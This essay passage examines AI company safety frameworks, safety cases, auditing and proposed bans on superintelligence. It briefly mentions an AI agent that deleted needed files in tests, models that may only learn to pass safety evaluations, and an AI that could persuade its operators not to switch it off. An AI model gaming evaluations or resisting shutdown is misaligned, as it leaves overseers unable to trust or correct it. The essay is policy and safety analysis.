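None of the four companies attaches a maximum probability to its phrase. Most of the numbers they give describe a model's abilities or the size of a harm. OpenAI, for example, calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Without a maximum probability, two companies could describe very different risks as "sufficiently minimized". If a model could cause an accident that kills 1,000 people, one company might accept a 1 in 100 chance of it, or 10 expected deaths, while another might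 accept only a 1 in a million chance, or 0.001 expected deaths.

Anthropic has also changed what it promises. It previously committed to reducing the risk from its own models to acceptable levels, whatever its competitors did. Its current policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace of development and the world could become less safe.

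This argument has some merit, but every company can use it. Suppose five developers each create a 1 in 1,000 risk of catastrophe a year. If one stops, the total falls only from about 5 in 1,000 to 4 in 1,000, so each can claim that stopping would achieve little. If all five reason this way, the total stays at 5 in 1,000. To try to limit this reasoning, Anthropic promises to disclose when it considers a model's risk significant in absolute terms, and its board must approve a decision that relies heavily on comparisons with competitors. If it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match a highly capable model, it promises to delay until it has a strong argument for safety.

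Frameworks can also go out of date quickly. In August 2026 OpenAI described its framework as obsolete for systems that can hack on their own, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework because its Astra model had come near a critical threshold for cyberattacks. OpenAI has a separate document for its legal duties, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and warns that the two may define catastrophic risk differently.

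### How a safety case works

Anthropic's "strong argument" resembles a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Britain formally introduced safety cases for its nuclear industry in 1965, and they later spread to railways, oil platforms and military aircraft.

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to free up space in its file store, the job that went wrong in Gray Swan's tests. The company's safety case might look like this:

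| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | In a year of use, the chance that the agent permanently destroys a file somebody needs is at most 1 in 100 |
| Argument | The agent rarely deletes a needed file, and when it does, the company can restore the file from a backup |
| Evidence | The agent deleted no needed file in 3,000 trial runs, and staff restored files successfully 300 times out of 300 |
| Residual doubt | The agent may behave differently in real work, and something may destroy a file and its backup together |

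The agent will do 1,000 runs a year. By the rule of three, 3,000 clean runs suggest that it deletes a needed file at most once in 1,000 runs, or about once a year. The 300 successful restorations suggest that a backup fails at most once in 100 attempts. Multiplying these limits gives at most 0.01 permanent losses a year, which matches the claim. Each bound has 95% confidence, so the company can be at least 90% confident that both hold.

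The argument matters as much as the evidence, because it shows a reviewer where to look for mistakes. Here the multiplication assumes that the agent's mistakes and the backup's failures are independent. A reviewer might ask whether the agent can also delete backups. If it can, it might delete a file and its backup in the same run while trying to free up space. The company could then move the backups to a server that the agent cannot reach, which would make the system safer and the argument stronger.

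Some doubt would remain, because somebody might notice a missing file only after the backup had expired, or the agent might encounter a kind of file that the trials left out. A manager still has to decide whether to accept that risk.

### What AI safety cases lack

In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have borrowed the safety case from older industries but left out much of the method. Aircraft engineers base their case on the decisions they made throughout the design, and test flights are only part of their evidence. AI safety cases mostly start with a finished model and rely on the fact that testers could not make it do anything dangerous. Feakins and colleagues want the case to begin before training, when developers can still choose what text to leave out of the training data, and to continue until the company withdraws the model.

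Critics also find gaps in the arguments. One AI safety case claims that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, and cites evidence without arguing why it is enough. Developers also disagree on which harms to cover. An influential proposal counts only catastrophes that cause thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. Feakins and colleagues ask what a developer should do about a model with badly specified goals that has so far done only minor harm. Carmakers have an international standard to help with such questions, but AI developers have nothing comparable.

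Older industries have also produced bad safety cases. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its makers and the Ministry of Defence had recently finished its safety case. An official inquiry found the document full of errors because the people involved had assumed the aircraft was safe and treated the work as box-ticking. Feakins and colleagues call this "paper safety" and warn that AI developers could do the same.

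Their treatment of extreme risks is less convincing. They point out that the severity of an existential catastrophe seems infinite, so even a negligible chance of one would count as an enormous risk. They suggest that ALARP's test of gross disproportion solves this problem. But if the loss is infinite, no finite cost can be grossly disproportionate to it. ALARP helps only after somebody has put a finite value on the loss, as HSE does for a single death.

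*Clear, Compelling Arguments* assumes that AI developers can learn to argue more like aircraft engineers. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, explain why this may be hard. They compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events, such as the FAA's rule that no single failure may destroy an airliner. AI developers cannot yet verify their models in this way, because they "grow" a model from data and computing power and have no complete "first-principles blueprint" of how it works. Like the supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI, Touzet and colleagues want more research into verifiable systems.

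They also argue that developers often measure the wrong thing. A high score on a virology test shows that a model has a dangerous ability, but the risk also depends on who would use it, whether they could get the materials, and how many people the disease would reach. Touzet and colleagues suggest that developers estimate the probability and harm at each step, and that regulators compare the result with a limit set in advance. This would supply the number that company frameworks lack. But estimates of an AI catastrophe can differ by orders of magnitude, so a company near the limit could probably find an estimate below it.

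General-purpose models are especially hard to assess because people use them for so many things, whereas a kettle's maker can list nearly all of its uses. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, argues that nobody can properly evaluate a model's risks without specifying the conditions in which it will operate, as makers of self-driving cars do. She also warns against assuming that an AI is safe because it does what its developers want, since what they want may itself be harmful. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, thinks that applying these assessment methods to highly capable AI immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

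Many people now want outside experts to audit developers' safety claims. But the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies seldom make structured claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. Companies report how models score on tests of good behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught the models to do well on those tests.

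### Are the models safe or only secure?

In *The Conscience Fallacy*, the computer scientist Shubhendra Pal Singhal draws on sociology and safety engineering to argue that company frameworks provide security and call it safety. A security system enforces a boundary its owner sets, whereas safety, as ISO/IEC define it, depends on how much risk society will tolerate. A gun locked in a cabinet is secure, but a society is safe from guns only if people don't shoot one another, which also depends on laws, training and customs.

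On this view, the frameworks check whether a model stays within limits its developer chose. They don't show that society would accept the combined risk from the model, its users and the software connected to it. The "conscience" of the title is the judgement a model acquires from its training data, from people who rank its answers, and from principles its developer writes. The fallacy is to believe that a system is safe because its model has such a conscience. A model can refuse a request it recognises as harmful, but it cannot check what a user has left unsaid or what other programs will do with its answer. Every copy of the model also has the same flaws in its judgement, so adding more copies gives no protection.

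Singhal wants incident reports to record who made the relevant decisions as well as what the model did. Developers that keep their methods secret would have to show that their model did not cause a reported harm, which would reverse the usual burden of proof.

Developers can reply that they already look beyond the model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes "defense in depth", with isolated computers during research, close monitoring when staff use a model, and further protection against misuse after release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* partly answers Feakins and colleagues' complaint, because the company now thinks developers should be required to produce structured safety documents before continuing certain kinds of training. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those for aviation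 or nuclear power will be hard.

Singhal accepts that such safeguards are necessary and may reduce risk, but objects that the developer still chooses the risks, sets the thresholds and decides whether its own safeguards are good enough. Anthropic partly agrees, and thinks third parties should ideally decide which safety arguments are adequate. For now, its chief executive and another senior employee normally make the final decision. Its policy requires an outside review when a model can automate much of AI research and the company has removed important details from its public risk report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at other times.

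Singhal is right about who decides, but that doesn't establish how dangerous the models are, because a boundary drawn by a developer could still keep the risk very low. Society also hasn't agreed on a tolerable level of AI risk for developers to meet. Boiler safety began similarly, when engineers wrote a code that states later made law. But those engineers wrote it through a professional society, and no boilermaker could simply approve its own rules. Britain has so far chosen a cooperative approach. The AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that AI has outpaced several practices for managing its risks, but the institute wants to help the industry develop better ones rather than impose them.

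### Proof, consensus or prohibition

Some critics think even independent auditors would not be enough. Under one proposal, auditors would review a developer's safety case, and the developer would have to stop if they found it unconvincing. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that nobody knows how to make a compelling case for a model capable enough to be dangerous, so auditors would have to rely on unprincipled judgement while companies pressed them to approve. He adds that checking only before release might be too late, because somebody could steal a dangerous model before then. He wants immediate limits on AI research and, if possible, an international ban until scientists know how to build powerful AI safely.

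In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a well-known statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers could build it "safely and controllably", as well as "strong public buy-in". Signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose work helped lead to modern AI.

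The superintelligence statement calls for a prohibition that would last until scientists agree that development is safe and the public supports it. This condition doesn't require proof and need not mean absolute safety, since scientists can agree that a bridge is safe without claiming that it could never fall. But the statement doesn't specify how many scientists must agree or how anyone would measure public support. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, dismissed the statement as too vague to turn into policy.

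Another objection is that the test is impossible to meet, because scientists cannot study a system that nobody may build. This is too strong, since AI researchers can learn from weaker systems, and physicists became confident that an atomic bomb would not ignite the air before anyone had exploded one. But the physicists had a well-tested theory of nuclear reactions. AI has no such theory, and consensus could take decades. Supporters of the test would answer that people should not build superintelligence if nobody can show it to be safe. Opponents would reply that people would die during the delay from diseases it might have cured.

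In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Congress would define what is banned, and officials and courts would have to decide which systems fall under the ban.

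The magazine Reason objected in November 2026 that the Act would criminalise today's AI. A ban on superintelligence alone might take effect only once a dangerous system existed, but a ban on its precursors is likely to cover systems that people already use. Casar has since made a priority of a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. This ban would also need a threshold, because developers already use AI in their research. Anthropic's threshold for automated research is a model that could replace all its researchers at a competitive cost, or signs that AI has doubled the pace of progress. A law that used this threshold would allow current work to continue, but officials might not know that a company had crossed it until afterwards.

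On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, made a broader demand that countries agree humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will hold the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and Burnham wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses. The principle of human control alone would not ban any particular system or require developers to prove anything. The independent checks could give outsiders a role in judging compliance, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI law.

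Taken literally, "always" demands absolute safety from loss of control, which no developer could demonstrate. The principle is more reasonable as a long-term goal, like Vision Zero. Whether it is reasonable also depends on what control means. If people must approve every action, the principle would rule out many useful machines, including some that protect people. A table saw that stops when it touches a finger, for example, acts before anyone could approve the decision. Requiring only that people be able to switch a system off would allow the saw, but it might also allow an AI that could persuade its operators not to switch it off.
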